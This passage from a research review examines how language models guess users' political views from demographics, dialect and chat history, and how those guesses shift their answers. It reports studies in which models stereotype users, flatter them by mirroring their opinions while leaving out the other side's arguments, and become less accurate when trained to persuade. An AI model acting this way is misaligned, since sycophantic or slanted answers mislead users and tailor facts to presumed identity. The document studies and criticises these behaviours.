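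Jeoung and colleagues partly reduced the exaggeration with a more specific warning, which explained to models how people come to overestimate a group's distinctive traits. Wang and colleagues got somewhat more realistic answers by giving a model a name that suggested an identity instead of stating the identity. They also recovered some variety by increasing the randomness of the model's word choices, but neither change removed the problem.

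Larger models did not stereotype less, either. Chen and colleagues found that the two Claude models exaggerated the effect of demographics at least as much as the small Llama model, and often more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has since been replaced, and its successors may behave differently, but these results give no reason to expect that greater capability alone will reduce stereotyping.

Leaving out part of the profile worked better, although the effect depended on the trait. Removing sex cut Claude's largest error for men or women by 42%, and removing education cut its largest error for any educational group by 64%. But removing race moved its estimate for Black voters from within a point of the truth to 18.5 points too Republican. Hiding every sensitive trait from a model would therefore correct some of its stereotypes while making it much worse at guessing how Black Americans vote.

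## What models pick up about politics from ordinary conversation

Few users give an assistant a list of their traits. The retired driver is more likely to ask for a soup recipe, help with a letter to the council or a museum's opening hours, so any guess about her politics has to start from messages like these. Her own words could be better evidence than a profile, which only suggests what is typical of people like her. But most of what people type into an assistant has no obvious connection with politics.

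### Guessing a party from forum posts

*LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* tests how well models can infer people's politics from their posts on two websites. On Debate.org, members argued for or against a proposition, and 3,511 of the debaters had listed themselves as Republicans or Democrats. On Reddit, the researchers chose 1,992 people whose comments were well received in a forum for conservatives or in one for Democrats, and assumed that each person supported that side. They kept only these people's recent comments from outside those two forums.

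GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B read one text at a time, named a party and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Each text contained everything one person had written in a single debate or Reddit forum.

The researchers scored the guesses with a measure called F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the people a model calls Democrats who really are Democrats. Recall is the share of the real Democrats whom the model finds. Then:

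F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans write one text each, and a model labels 120 of them Democrats, 70 correctly. For Democrats, its precision is 58% and its recall is 70%, which combine to give an F1 of 0.64. It labels the other 80 people Republicans, 50 correctly, for an F1 of 0.56. The average of the two F1 scores, or macro F1, is 0.60, and the model's accuracy is also 60%. Accuracy and macro F1 diverge when a model gives one answer much more often than the other. If it labelled everyone a Democrat, its accuracy would be 50%, but it would identify no Republicans, so its macro F1 would be only 0.33, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

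GPT-4o scored 0.647 on Debate.org and 0.624 on Reddit when given a single text, while Llama scored 0.619 and 0.534. These figures include texts about politics. On texts that weren't about politics, GPT-4o scored 0.619 and 0.606, slightly better than chance.

GPT-4o's guesses about a person's politics were close to random when it gave its lowest confidence rating, but scored above 0.8 when it gave its highest. For each person, the researchers therefore kept only the texts about which the model was most confident and took the majority guess. On non-political texts, this raised GPT-4o's score to 0.685 on Debate.org and 0.799 on Reddit.

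Each Reddit user had written in about 23 forums, so there were many chances for at least one text to reveal their politics. When the researchers ran the same test on a fifth of the texts at a time, the score was only 0.689, probably because the model had fewer texts to choose from for each person. An assistant that can search months of old chats is better placed to guess a user's politics than one that sees a single conversation.

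### How political the "non-political" texts were

The score of 0.799 overstates what small talk reveals. GPT-4o had sorted the Reddit forums into topics from their descriptions, and it labelled forums called FOXNEWS, climateskeptics, AskLibertarians and MarchAgainstNazis as non-political. When the researchers trained a classifier to remove political-looking texts and repeated the test on half of the users, GPT-4o's score fell to 0.722. The classifier was not very good at recognising political texts on Reddit, so some probably remained.

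The people in the study were also unusually easy to classify, because everyone had either declared a party or won approval in a partisan forum. Nobody was undecided, apolitical or a supporter of another party. Suppose a model correctly classifies 72% of committed partisans, but a fifth of an assistant's users support neither main party. If the model has to assign every user to one of those two parties, it will be right for at most about 58% of them. Debaters also spend their time defending opinions, which someone asking an assistant how to descale a kettle does not do.

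GPT-4o could infer people's politics much better from some subjects than others. On Debate.org, it scored 0.750 from a person's debates about politics, 0.742 from those about religion, 0.698 for science and 0.687 for health. It did worse for sports, music, fashion and films. Scores tended to be higher for topics whose debates were worded like political ones, and for topics that attracted people who also debated politics.

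Words associated with confident guesses included "tax", "abortion" and "climate", but also "Tesla", "boomer" and "Taylor Swift". Some of these words are informative because one side uses them more. For instance, Democrats were more likely to mention Taylor Swift. Republicans and Democrats used "minimum wage" about equally often in debates on economics, but GPT-4o was still confident about texts that contained it, presumably because it was responding to what people said about the minimum wage. The driver's question mentions the minimum wage without expressing a view for or against it.

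Cultural cues can also go out of date. Posts about entertainment revealed more about users' politics in Reddit comments collected in 2024 than in Debate.org debates from 2007 to 2018. The researchers suggest that lifestyles may have become more political in the meantime.

### Newer models and stated opinions

GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B are old models, and newer ones differ widely in whether they will guess at all. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) had scripted users chat with six models about a single issue and reveal their opinion of it over several messages. Each user later asked the model to place them on a scale from 0 (conservative) to 10 (liberal). The table shows how many of 250 users each model placed after a conversation about abortion or climate change. The last two columns give the average placement of the firmest opponents and supporters of legal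 abortion.

| Model | Placed, abortion | Placed, climate | Firmest opponents | Firmest supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73 | 4 | 0.3 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80 | 75 | 3.8 | 7.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 248 | 250 | 0.1 | 9.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 124 | 152 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 167 | 69 | 0.1 | 9.9 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 128 | 90 | 3.1 | 8.0 |

Timoneda treats the placements as correct because they rise with the opinions in the script. But the scripted users had no opinions on taxes, unions or wages, so they had no overall ideology for a model to identify correctly. Grok, Gemma and DeepSeek put firm opponents of abortion at the far conservative end of the scale. If the driver opposed abortion because of her faith but also wanted a much higher minimum wage, these models would probably have placed her there too after hearing only her view on abortion. Claude's average of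 3.8 is less extreme, so it better allows for mixed views like hers.

### What 38 students thought of the guesses

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) asked real users whether models' guesses about them were right, a question scripted users can't answer. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges used a chatbot built on GPT-4.1 Mini for whatever they would normally ask an assistant, sending 90 messages each on average. They discussed topics such as recipes, job applications, statistics, Latin and anime, and said only a little about politics. The researchers then gave each student's whole history to GPT-4.1 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4, and told both models to infer as much as possible about the student's views on American politics and describe them in up to 100 words.

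Of the 38 students, 71% rated GPT-4.1 Mini's description of their political views as somewhat or very accurate, and 45% rated Claude's that way. These percentages count students who reported that a model had not inferred any of their views, so a model that abstained more had fewer chances to be accurate. Both models abstained far more often about politics than about personality. The gap between them may therefore reflect how often each model guessed as much as its skill.

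"Somewhat accurate" is also an easy standard to meet. Many students would recognise themselves in a description of someone who values fairness and distrusts extremes. As a rough baseline, 17 students called themselves liberal or very liberal and 10 called themselves moderate. If a model had described everyone as mildly liberal, and all 27 had accepted that as somewhat accurate, it would also have scored 71%. Showing each student a paragraph written about somebody else would have been a useful check. Jain and colleagues found no significant differences in accuracy between demographic groups, but their sample was too small to rule them out.

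When a model had guessed a student's views accurately, its explanations of political topics matched those views more closely.

### Reading a guess inside the model

All these experiments asked for a guess, and a model might form one only because someone asked. Researchers can look for unspoken guesses with a linear probe, a small statistical model that predicts a fact about the user from the language model's activations. Neplenbroek and colleagues built theirs as follows:

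1. They gave a language model opening messages that stated a trait, such as "I am a 16-year-old", and others that stated none.
2. After each message they inserted an unfinished sentence, "I think the age of this user is", and recorded the activations at that point.
3. They fitted the probe by finding weights for the activations that best separated the groups, with an extra category for "no information".
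4. They checked the probe on opening messages that they had not used to fit it.
5. They inserted the same unfinished sentence at later points in new conversations, without leaving it in the conversation, and noted which group the probe named.

The arithmetic is simple when a probe has to separate one group from everyone else. Let *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on be the activations, and *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on the probe's weights. Then:

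*s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …

probability of the group = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*s*))

If a model had only two activations, 2 and −1, and the weights for "female" were 0.8 and 0.3, then *s* would be 1.3 and the probe would give a 79% probability that the user was a woman. Real models have thousands of activations at each layer, but the calculation is the same.

Neplenbroek and colleagues then used the probes on their simulated conversations. When users revealed no race and discussed neutral topics, the probe for Gemma 2 9B classified them as Asian in 7.4% of conversations. When they discussed things stereotypically linked to Asian people, such as miso soup, the figure was 98.8%. For Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from zero to 24.6%. When users asked the models directly about their own race or another trait, the models almost never named the stereotyped group. But when a user who had discussed stereotypically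 Asian topics asked Llama for a story about attending a festival "from my culture", it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

Probes were more accurate when users stated their identity, but they still made errors. When users introduced themselves as members of one group and then discussed things associated with another, Llama's probe predicted the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. Gemma's probe did worse for several groups. For example, after White users discussed stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, it predicted the stereotyped group more often than the one they had stated. An assistant that relied only on what users say about their identity would have to avoid this mistake.

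The researchers also used the same weights to change how the models represented the user. They multiplied the weights for the user's stated group by a chosen factor and added them to the model's activations, a technique called steering. With steering, the stated group was the model's most likely completion of the unfinished sentence by the end of the conversation in more than 77% of cases. Steering worked badly for users who had stated nothing, at least in these small models. When the researchers steered towards "no information", the models' answers mentioned the stereotyped group even more often.

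Probe results can be misleading, though. These probes were trained on explicit introductions, and similar detectors in the work by Holmov and colleagues did far worse on natural conversation. The probes for Llama and Gemma also tended to classify simulated users as children, even when the users discussed only neutral topics. The experiment didn't include politics, so it shows that hobbies can shift a model's guess about a user's group, but not that this shift changes its guess about how the user votes.

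### Showing users the guess

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe a prototype that used probes to show users what LLaMa2Chat-13B appeared to assume about their age, gender, education and socio-economic status. The guesses appeared beside an ordinary chat window, each with a percentage. Users could click on a guess to correct it, which steered the model and produced a new answer.

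On artificial conversations like those used for training, the probes were right at least 94% of the time. With 19 real users, accuracy across age, gender and education averaged 78% after six messages. But all 19 had a degree and at least 17 were between 18 and 34, so a display that always showed "adult, college-educated, female" would have been right at least 82% of the time. Over all messages, accuracy was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women.

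The dashboard could be useful even when it was wrong about the user, because it often matched the model's behavior. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed that the model had classified him as a woman. The controls also revealed effects that users would not have known to look for. When the same man set socio-economic status to low, the model shortened his requested ten-day trip to the Maldives to eight days.

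Five participants were uncomfortable seeing the model's guesses about them, and seven worried about privacy. But they also valued being able to see and change the guesses. One said that if the user model was always there, they would "rather see it and be able to adjust it".

A similar display for politics would show the driver that the assistant had guessed she was a Labour supporter. But to correct the guess, she would have to tell the assistant how she actually votes. One participant raised a similar problem with class, that a poor user might not enjoy having to set the dial to "low". A button to clear the guess would avoid this, if clearing worked better than steering towards "no information" did.

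### Guesses from no evidence

Some models will guess a user's demographics even without any cues. *DAIQ* (Panda, Patel and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models by giving them 212 questions with no demographic cues, such as what to know before going on a cruise, and telling them to infer the writer's gender, race, socio-economic status and education, and whether the writer lived in a city. The right response was to decline. GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 guessed nearly every time, while GPT-5 almost never did. Some models were selective, such as Qwen2.5-72B, which seldom guessed gender or race but guessed education for more than 95% of the questions.

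Most models usually guessed that the writer was male, White, well-off, urban and highly educated. One model's explanation cited a cruise as a sign of spare income and a request for information as a sign of education. When a model guessed that the writer was a woman, its explanation tended to cite caring, empathy or planning, whereas it often treated "male" as needing no explanation.

The prompt demanded a guess, so the experiment measures how readily models comply more than what they assume unprompted. An instruction that encouraged them to abstain removed most of the guesses without retraining. The results also bear on the students' ratings, because GPT-4.1 Mini, whose political descriptions the students accepted more often, was one of the models that guessed about almost everyone in this experiment.

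The default writer would be a poor basis for guessing a user's vote. In the United States, people with degrees and people who live in cities lean Democratic, while White people and men lean Republican. The model would also have made up all four of these traits.

### Reading politics or guessing a group

GPT-4o scored between 0.62 and 0.65 from a single forum text, close to the 64% accuracy that Kim and Zilinsky's models achieved from five demographic traits. The comparison is rough because Kim and Zilinsky studied voters in general, not just committed partisans, but it suggests that one text is no better evidence than a basic profile. A person's most revealing texts, with scores of 0.72 or above, are better evidence than a profile but still much weaker than a stated party.

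These scores don't show how a model gets from words to a party. It might connect them directly, as when someone argues that taxes are too high. Or it might first guess what group the writer belongs to, then guess how that group votes. Let *g* stand for each group the writer might belong to. If a word reveals nothing about politics except through the group, then:

P(party | word) = sum over all groups of P(party | *g*) × P(*g* | word)

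Suppose 30% of an assistant's British users live in the north of England, and 40% of those users support Labour, compared with 30% of users elsewhere. Before a user writes anything, the assistant should put the chance that she supports Labour at 33%. If she then writes "nowt", and 90% of the users who write "nowt" are northerners, the chance rises to 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.30, or 39%. The word is strong evidence that she lives in the north, but it raises the chance that she supports Labour by only six percentage points. Slang, recipes and hobbies will often work like this, and a guess based on them has all the weaknesses of a guess from demographics, plus the risk of getting the group wrong.

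GPT-4o probably used both routes in the forum experiment. The phrase "minimum wage" was about equally common on both sides, so the model must have relied on something else in those texts, most likely the argument. A fondness for Taylor Swift is more ambiguous, because the model could have inferred from it that the writer was a young woman, and from that a Democrat. Debates about religion are even harder to classify, since a defence of the Bible is both an opinion and a sign of belonging to a church. The researchers did not record the writers' age, sex or religion, so the results can't separate the two routes.

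A developer could separate them by telling the model the user's group in advance. If a remark about Taylor Swift works only by suggesting a young woman, it should stop affecting the political guess once the model knows the user's age and sex:

P(party | group, remark) = P(party | group)

If the guess still changes, either the remark adds political information or the model is counting the same evidence twice. Comparing the guesses with how such users vote would show which.

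The driver needs a different remedy depending on which route the assistant takes. If it takes her for a Labour voter because "nowt" and a pie recipe suggest a working-class northerner, it is stereotyping her, and telling it more about herself might correct the guess. If it bases the guess on how she always describes strikes from the strikers' side, it is using the kind of individualised evidence Thomson asked for. That guess is more likely to be right, but it comes closer to the inquiry into undisclosed opinions that Rumbold and Wilson object to.

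## How a guess about politics changes the answer

An assistant's guess that the retired driver votes Labour affects her only if it changes the answers she gets. To test this, researchers need to compare two answers to the same question, one written with the evidence about her and one without. They also need to know how much answers vary when nothing about the user changes. Most experiments so far gave models political opinions or labels, and only a few varied an age, a dialect or a name.

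### Answers written with and without a user's history

Jain and colleagues reused two weeks of chats they had collected from 38 American students. They had GPT-4.1 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 explain one policy the US government could adopt on each of ten topics: abortion, climate change, criminal justice, election integrity, healthcare, higher education, immigration, inflation, taxes and trade. For each topic, a student saw two answers from the same model in random order, one written with access to the student's whole chat history and one written without any of it. Students rated each answer from 1 ("very dissimilar to my political views") to 4 ("very similar").

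If the history led to perspective sycophancy, it would raise the ratings. On average they hardly changed, rising by 0.18 points for Claude and falling by 0.04 for GPT, and either change could easily be due to chance.

Answers came closer to students' views when the model had inferred those views correctly. Students had rated each model's description of their politics from −2 (very inaccurate) to +2 (very accurate), with 0 if the model had inferred nothing. Each step up this scale went with a rise in closeness of 0.20 points for Claude and 0.12 for GPT. A very accurate description, compared with no inference, therefore went with a rise of about 0.4 points for Claude and 0.24 for GPT. GPT's answers had less room to rise because they already averaged 3.22 without any history, compared with 2.64 for Claude.

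These estimates come from a small group of students and two models that have since been replaced. They may be too high, because students who thought a model had described them well may have been generous raters in general. If so, they would also have given higher ratings to the answers written without their history, and the regression did not account for that.

Students gave the two answers different ratings in 48% of pairs, sometimes even when the model could not describe their politics. Some of these differences probably reflect ordinary variation between answers, since the model could pick any policy on the topic each time.

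### ChatGPT with two sets of opinions

Karadal and Keküllüoğlu tested ChatGPT 4o with politics that users implied but never stated. They compared five versions of a user. Two had typically Republican opinions on four issues, including guns and abortion, and two had typically Democratic ones. In each pair, one version's opinions were stored in ChatGPT's memory and the other's in custom instructions, a settings box where users describe themselves. The fifth had no opinions. Each version asked the same eight questions, such as what the world's three biggest problems are and whether America should require voter registration.

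Some answers differed as a reader would expect. Asked how to improve America, ChatGPT advised the Republican version of the user with custom instructions to secure the border and set term limits for Congress, and advised the matching Democratic version to invest in clean energy and register voters automatically. Asked how to improve the world, it suggested church programmes and tighter borders to the Republican version, though that user had said nothing about religion or immigration.

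The numbers are less convincing. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu measured how similar two answers were by their vocabulary:

Jaccard similarity = distinct words in both answers ÷ distinct words in either answer

If two answers each contain 100 distinct words and share 40 of them, the similarity is 40 ÷ 160, or 0.25. The table shows averages over the questions.

| Answers compared | Similarity |
|---|---|
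| Democratic (custom instructions) and no opinions | 0.32 |
| Democratic (memory) and no opinions | 0.31 |
| Democratic (memory) and Democratic (custom instructions) | 0.30 |
| Republican (custom instructions) and no opinions | 0.26 |
| Republican (memory) and no opinions | 0.25 |
| Republican (memory) and Democratic (memory) | 0.24 |
| Republican (memory) and Republican (custom instructions) | 0.23 |

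The answers to the two Republican versions were no more alike than those to a Republican and a Democrat, which suggests that the inferred politics did not strongly shape the wording. The measure is crude, because an answer in favour of a border wall and an answer against one share many words. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu also asked six of the eight questions only once per version, so they could not separate the effect of politics from ordinary variation. When they asked for three news stories on two different days, the same version mostly got different stories.

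### From abortion to gun control

Timoneda dealt with that problem by running 50 conversations for every combination of model, topic and opinion. The scripted users revealed their view of abortion, then asked whether it should be legal and pressed twice for a direct answer. The table gives results for four of the six models. Answers are scored from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), and the averages include only answers that took a position.

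| Model | Answers that took no position | Lowest average for any group of users | Highest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 | 8.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 | 8.21 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 | 8.35 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 | 4.05 |

Gemma 4 never took a position. Claude Opus 4.8 took one in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and 3% of its answers to everyone else. An auditor who looked only at Claude's average position would miss this difference in how often it took one. Taking no position is not necessarily a fault. For a question like the driver's, an answer that sets out both sides without choosing one may be exactly what she needs.

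All six models went along with users' opinions about pineapple on pizza, so the ones that didn't adapt their answers on abortion were capable of doing so. On climate change, five of the six gave firm answers whatever the user believed, while Grok gave way most to sceptics.

Of these tests, the gun control question comes closest to showing a model acting on a guess about a user's politics. Users who had discussed only abortion asked whether people should have free access to guns. Grok's answers shifted with the user's view of abortion. Timoneda reports this only for Grok, although all six models could place users on a scale from conservative to liberal when asked.

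### Changing the question instead of the user

Developers' own tests mostly don't measure how demographic cues change a model's answers. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. On immigration, the neutral question asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the strongly conservative one complains of an invasion and asks why the army isn't there.

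A second model, GPT-5 thinking, graded each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. It checked for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting a political opinion as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing to answer without good reason. Among the older models, GPT-4o's worst score was 0.107 and o3's was 0.138. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Strongly worded liberal questions biased the answers more than strongly worded conservative ones did.

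OpenAI's test varies the wording of a question but not the identity of the user. If the driver and a café owner type the same neutral question about the minimum wage, the test could show whether an answer is one-sided, but not whether they would get different answers.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers show signs of political bias. If the grader sees one answer at a time, this estimate, too, leaves out unequal treatment of users, which, as Timoneda points out, is visible only across conversations. OpenAI could detect it by keeping each question fixed, adding facts about the user, and grading the answers in pairs.

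A user's wording also matters, because it is evidence of her politics. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on pairs of questions that differed only in loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". The answers to the two wordings were 0.74 points apart on average on a five-point scale, with each answer closer to the side that favours the term. In multiple-choice tests, changing the term made GPT-6 Luna switch sides on the issue in 20.9% of pairs, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 5.5 each switched in fewer than 1%. Switches were much rarer when these three models wrote free text.

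A model could mirror the politics of a user's wording without inferring anything about the user, because a loaded term could pull the answer towards text in which that term is common. A rule against guessing users' politics would not prevent this kind of mirroring.

### Changing only the user's demographics

In another part of the same experiment, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues kept the questions fixed and varied a short biography of the user. They built 2,700 biographies from combinations of political ideology, race, sex, age and education, then asked questions from American, British and Australian election surveys.

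Stated ideology clearly affected the answers. Answers to liberal and conservative users differed by 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna and between 0.83 and 1.48 for six open models. Race, sex, age and education had small and inconsistent effects. Ideology accounted for about 18% of the variation that other factors left unexplained in Claude's answers and 10% in GPT's, while no demographic trait accounted for more than 0.7% in either.

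This is the best evidence so far that current models respond far more to what users say about their politics than to their demographics. But when a biography stated the user's ideology, the model didn't need to guess it from her age, so the experiment may understate the effect of age alone. The biographies also left out religion, occupation and home town, which are most of what an assistant would know about the driver.

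A small model may hardly react to demographics. In *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), researchers replaced the entire demographic identity in the prompt and measured how much a small Mistral model's predictions of people's opinions changed. On one question, Americans aged 18 to 29 and those aged 50 to 64 actually differed by 11 points, but the model's predictions for them differed by only 1.7.

Models react much more strongly when a description of the user's group includes its politics. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models profiles of Pew Research Center's nine American political types. One profile describes the "Faith and Flag Conservatives" as an older, mostly White group aligned with the Republicans. The models then commented on short news items about policy, and other models scored the comments from −10 (left)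 to +10 (right).

Every model moved towards the politics of the profile, even when the user had expressed no opinion. The difference between the effects of right-wing and left-wing profiles ranged from 4.0 points for Mistral Small 3.2 to 15.8 for Kimi K2.5. These effects are large partly because the prompt told the model it was writing for a user with this background. A profile that mentions the Republicans is also closer to a stated party than to a demographic cue.

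The models that reacted most to profiles tended to react least to users' stated opinions. Llama-3.3-70B moved only 4.6 points with the profile but 10.3 with a stated opinion. Kimi moved 5.2 points against the stated opinion. A developer who tested only whether a model shifts toward stated opinions would have judged Kimi safe and missed its strong reaction to profiles.

### Cues in real conversations

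The driver's messages only hint at her age and background, while biographies and profiles state such details outright. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) studied the effect of such hints in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*. They took 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots, and added the same factual question to the end of each, such as whether climate change is making extreme weather more frequent and intense. They compared how likely Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B were to answer yes or no to people of different ages, sexes and ethnic groups.

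Both models more often gave older people answers that fit a conservative worldview. They gave more liberal answers to women than to men, and to Hispanic people than to White people. In Kearney and colleagues' plots, the average shifts for sex and ethnicity were small, roughly 0.1 in log-odds at most, which is enough to move a 50% chance of "yes" to about 52.5%. But the correct answer to a factual question is the same for everyone, so even a small shift is hard to defend.

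It is less clear that the models were guessing anyone's politics. Many of the original conversations were about values or controversial subjects, so some older users may have expressed conservative opinions that the models followed. The models also gave Black users more conservative answers than they gave White users, which fits poorly with a guess based on American votes, since Black Americans vote heavily Democratic. Most of the Black participants came from Africa, so the models may have been reacting to signs of nationality, or to something else in the conversations.

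*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* gives more reason for doubt. The researchers signalled race and sex to three models through four kinds of cue, then asked for advice about health, salaries and the law. Asked to identify the user's race, GPT-5.2 recognised Black users 99.3% of the time from an explicit statement of race, 9.7% from dialect and less than 2% from earlier conversations. Some of those conversations came from the collection Kearney and colleagues used.

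A cue can also change an answer without any guess about the user. One small model, OLMo2-7B, never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet dialect changed its advice more than it changed any other model's. It may have responded to the grammar itself. An experiment that uses one kind of cue can therefore mislead. For race, a single cue pointed in the opposite direction from the majority of cues in about a third of comparisons. None of the questions was about politics, but a test of whether "nowt" changes an answer on the minimum wage would face the same problem. If the answer changed, the tester would still need to find out whether the model had guessed that the user was a Labour voter or a northerner, or had just responded to the informal style.

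### Whether tailored messages persuade better

A political campaign that used an assistant would want to change users' opinions, not match them. The relevant measure is how much more a tailored message moves people than an untailored one:

effect of tailoring = opinion change after tailored messages − opinion change after untailored messages

In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) tested whether tailoring political messages to the reader makes them more persuasive. GPT-4 wrote messages on four political issues for 8,587 people, using details of some readers' demographics and politics. Untailored messages moved opinion by 6.20 percentage points and tailored ones by 4.83, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

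Salvi and colleagues (2025) seemed to find the opposite in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. Their 900 participants held short debates with another person or with GPT-4, and some opponents received the participant's age, sex, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. GPT-4 with these details was more persuasive than a human without them in 64.4% of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. Reports of the experiment describe this as an 81% increase in the odds of agreement, because odds of 64.4 to 35.6 are 1.81 to 1.

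Much of the disagreement comes from what the 81% figure compares. It combines two changes, from a person to GPT-4 and from no details to a full profile, so it is not the effect of tailoring alone. Its margin of error also runs from 26% to 161%. A much larger experiment found little benefit from personalisation in conversations, even though a conversation, like a debate, might give a model more chances to use what it knows about someone than a single message does. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. Personalisation added less than one percentage point on average. Training a model to persuade raised its effect by up to 51%, and instructions on how to argue raised it by up to 27%, but these methods also made its claims less accurate.

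So a campaign gains little by knowing that the driver is 61 and goes to Mass, because a well-argued message sent to everyone could change her opinion about as much. These results make demographic targeting look less dangerous than many people feared, but they don't reduce the concern about slanted answers, which can persuade users even when the assistant knows nothing about them.

Tailoring an answer to what someone has said may be more useful than tailoring it to a guess about their politics. Timoneda cites an experiment by Costello and colleagues in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%. The model responded to the evidence each person had offered for the theory, without having to guess which party the person supported.

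### The cost of a wrong guess

The simplest harm is an answer that doesn't address the user's concerns. If the driver left her union over a strike, an answer built around union arguments would suit her poorly, and she might feel that the assistant was talking to somebody else. ChatGPT's advice about church programmes would have been just as irrelevant to an atheist who opposed gun control.

A wrong guess can also override what the user has said. When Fu and colleagues combined a "Committed Conservative" profile with a left-wing opinion in the user's own words, answers from both Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B moved almost seven points to the right. The exact figures are uncertain because the judges agreed less about answers to these mixed prompts, but the direction of the shift matters most for people whose politics differ from their group's. A trade unionist who votes Conservative could tell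 an assistant so and still receive an answer written for a Labour voter.

The students' ratings are also weak evidence of this cost. Jain and colleagues fitted a straight line to them, which implies that a very inaccurate reading would move answers as far from the user's views as a very accurate one would move them closer. They did not test wrong guesses separately, so the true effect could be smaller or larger.

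### The cost and benefit of a right guess

When the guess is right, the user may be pleased with a less informative answer. In the experiment by Fu and colleagues, the judges found that 9% of answers left out one side's facts or arguments when the model had no information about the user, compared with 20% when it had a political profile and 28% when the user had stated an opinion. The share of answers that presented one position as the only defensible one rose from 18% with no information to 30% with a profile and 38% with a stated opinion. A profile therefore did less damage than a stated opinion, but the damage may be harder to detect, since a user who has only asked a question has no reason to suspect flattery.

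It is unclear how much this narrows what people know. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues did not measure effects on users or compare assistants with social media, so they can't say whether mirrored answers are narrower than what people already read. Some people also dislike being imitated accurately. Jain and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained models on participants' social media posts, and many participants called the results creepy or invasive.

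There is little evidence that guessing a user's politics is beneficial. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) provides the most promising evidence, reporting that a personalised model can make people's beliefs more accurate. However, participants gave their age, sex, state, occupation and party before the experiment, so the model did not have to guess their politics. To show that personalisation caused the improvement, researchers would also have to compare this model with an equally accurate one that had no information about its users.

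Better standard answers may achieve some of what tailoring is meant to achieve. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, the political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors found that users overwhelmingly saw a left-wing slant in some of the most popular models. A small change to the prompt made many of the models more neutral, and more users trusted the result.

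## What the law says about inferring political opinions

In 2017 Austria's postal company, Österreichische Post, began to estimate which political parties people were drawn to from facts such as their age, education and address. It sold addresses to advertisers, including political parties. The legal dispute over these estimates lasted until June 2026. The company's practice closely resembles an assistant's guess about the retired driver, because it inferred each person's politics from demographics rather than from anything the person had said.

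### How Austrian Post rated people

The Verwaltungsgerichtshof's *TE Vwgh Erkenntnis 2021/12/14 Ro 2021/04/0007* (2021), a judgment of Austria's highest administrative court, sets out the method:

1. Polling firms asked people anonymously how interested they were in each party's election advertising, and recorded their age, education, income and place of residence.
2. The company sorted the population into marketing groups by these traits.
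3. It used the polls and regional election results to calculate how likely the members of each group were to want each party's advertising. Religious affiliation also entered the calculation.
4. It placed named people in the groups and gave each person the group's result.

A person's record then held a name, an address, a date of birth and, for each of five parties, a rating of "very low", "low", "high" or "very high". The company did not ask for consent.

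Everyone in a group received the same ratings, so an Austrian bus driver who had left her union over a strike would have been rated the same as one who had led the strike. Customers saw a label such as "high" beside a name, but not the probability behind it. Interest in a party's advertising is also only indirect evidence of how someone votes, since an undecided voter might read every leaflet.

### A rating attached to a name

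The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal data. Article 9 bans the processing of personal data that reveal political opinions, religious beliefs, trade union membership, ethnic origin and several other things, unless an exception applies. Lawyers call these special category data. For a company that wants to profile its customers, the most important exception is explicit consent. Because the list includes religious beliefs and union membership, Article 9 can apply to data about the driver's church or union before anyone uses them to infer a vote.

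Austria's data protection authority opened an investigation in January 2019 after press reports about the ratings. A month later, it ordered the company to stop processing the ratings and delete them. The Federal Administrative Court upheld the ban in November 2020 but dropped the deletion order because the company had already deleted everything it did not need for litigation. The Supreme Administrative Court rejected the company's appeal in December 2021.

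Austrian Post had argued that its ratings described anonymous groups, and that if they counted as personal data, nobody could publish an analysis of how different groups had voted. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof replied that such an analysis does not describe any individual, whereas the company had attached its ratings to named people. It added that a probability about a named person is personal data even if it is wrong. On this reasoning, the statistic that people in former mining towns lean towards Labour becomes information about the driver when it is recorded in her file.

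### Whether a guess can reveal an opinion

The company's other main argument was that data can reveal a person's opinion only if the data come from that person or their actions. This resembles Thomson's demand for individualised evidence, which a group average does not meet.

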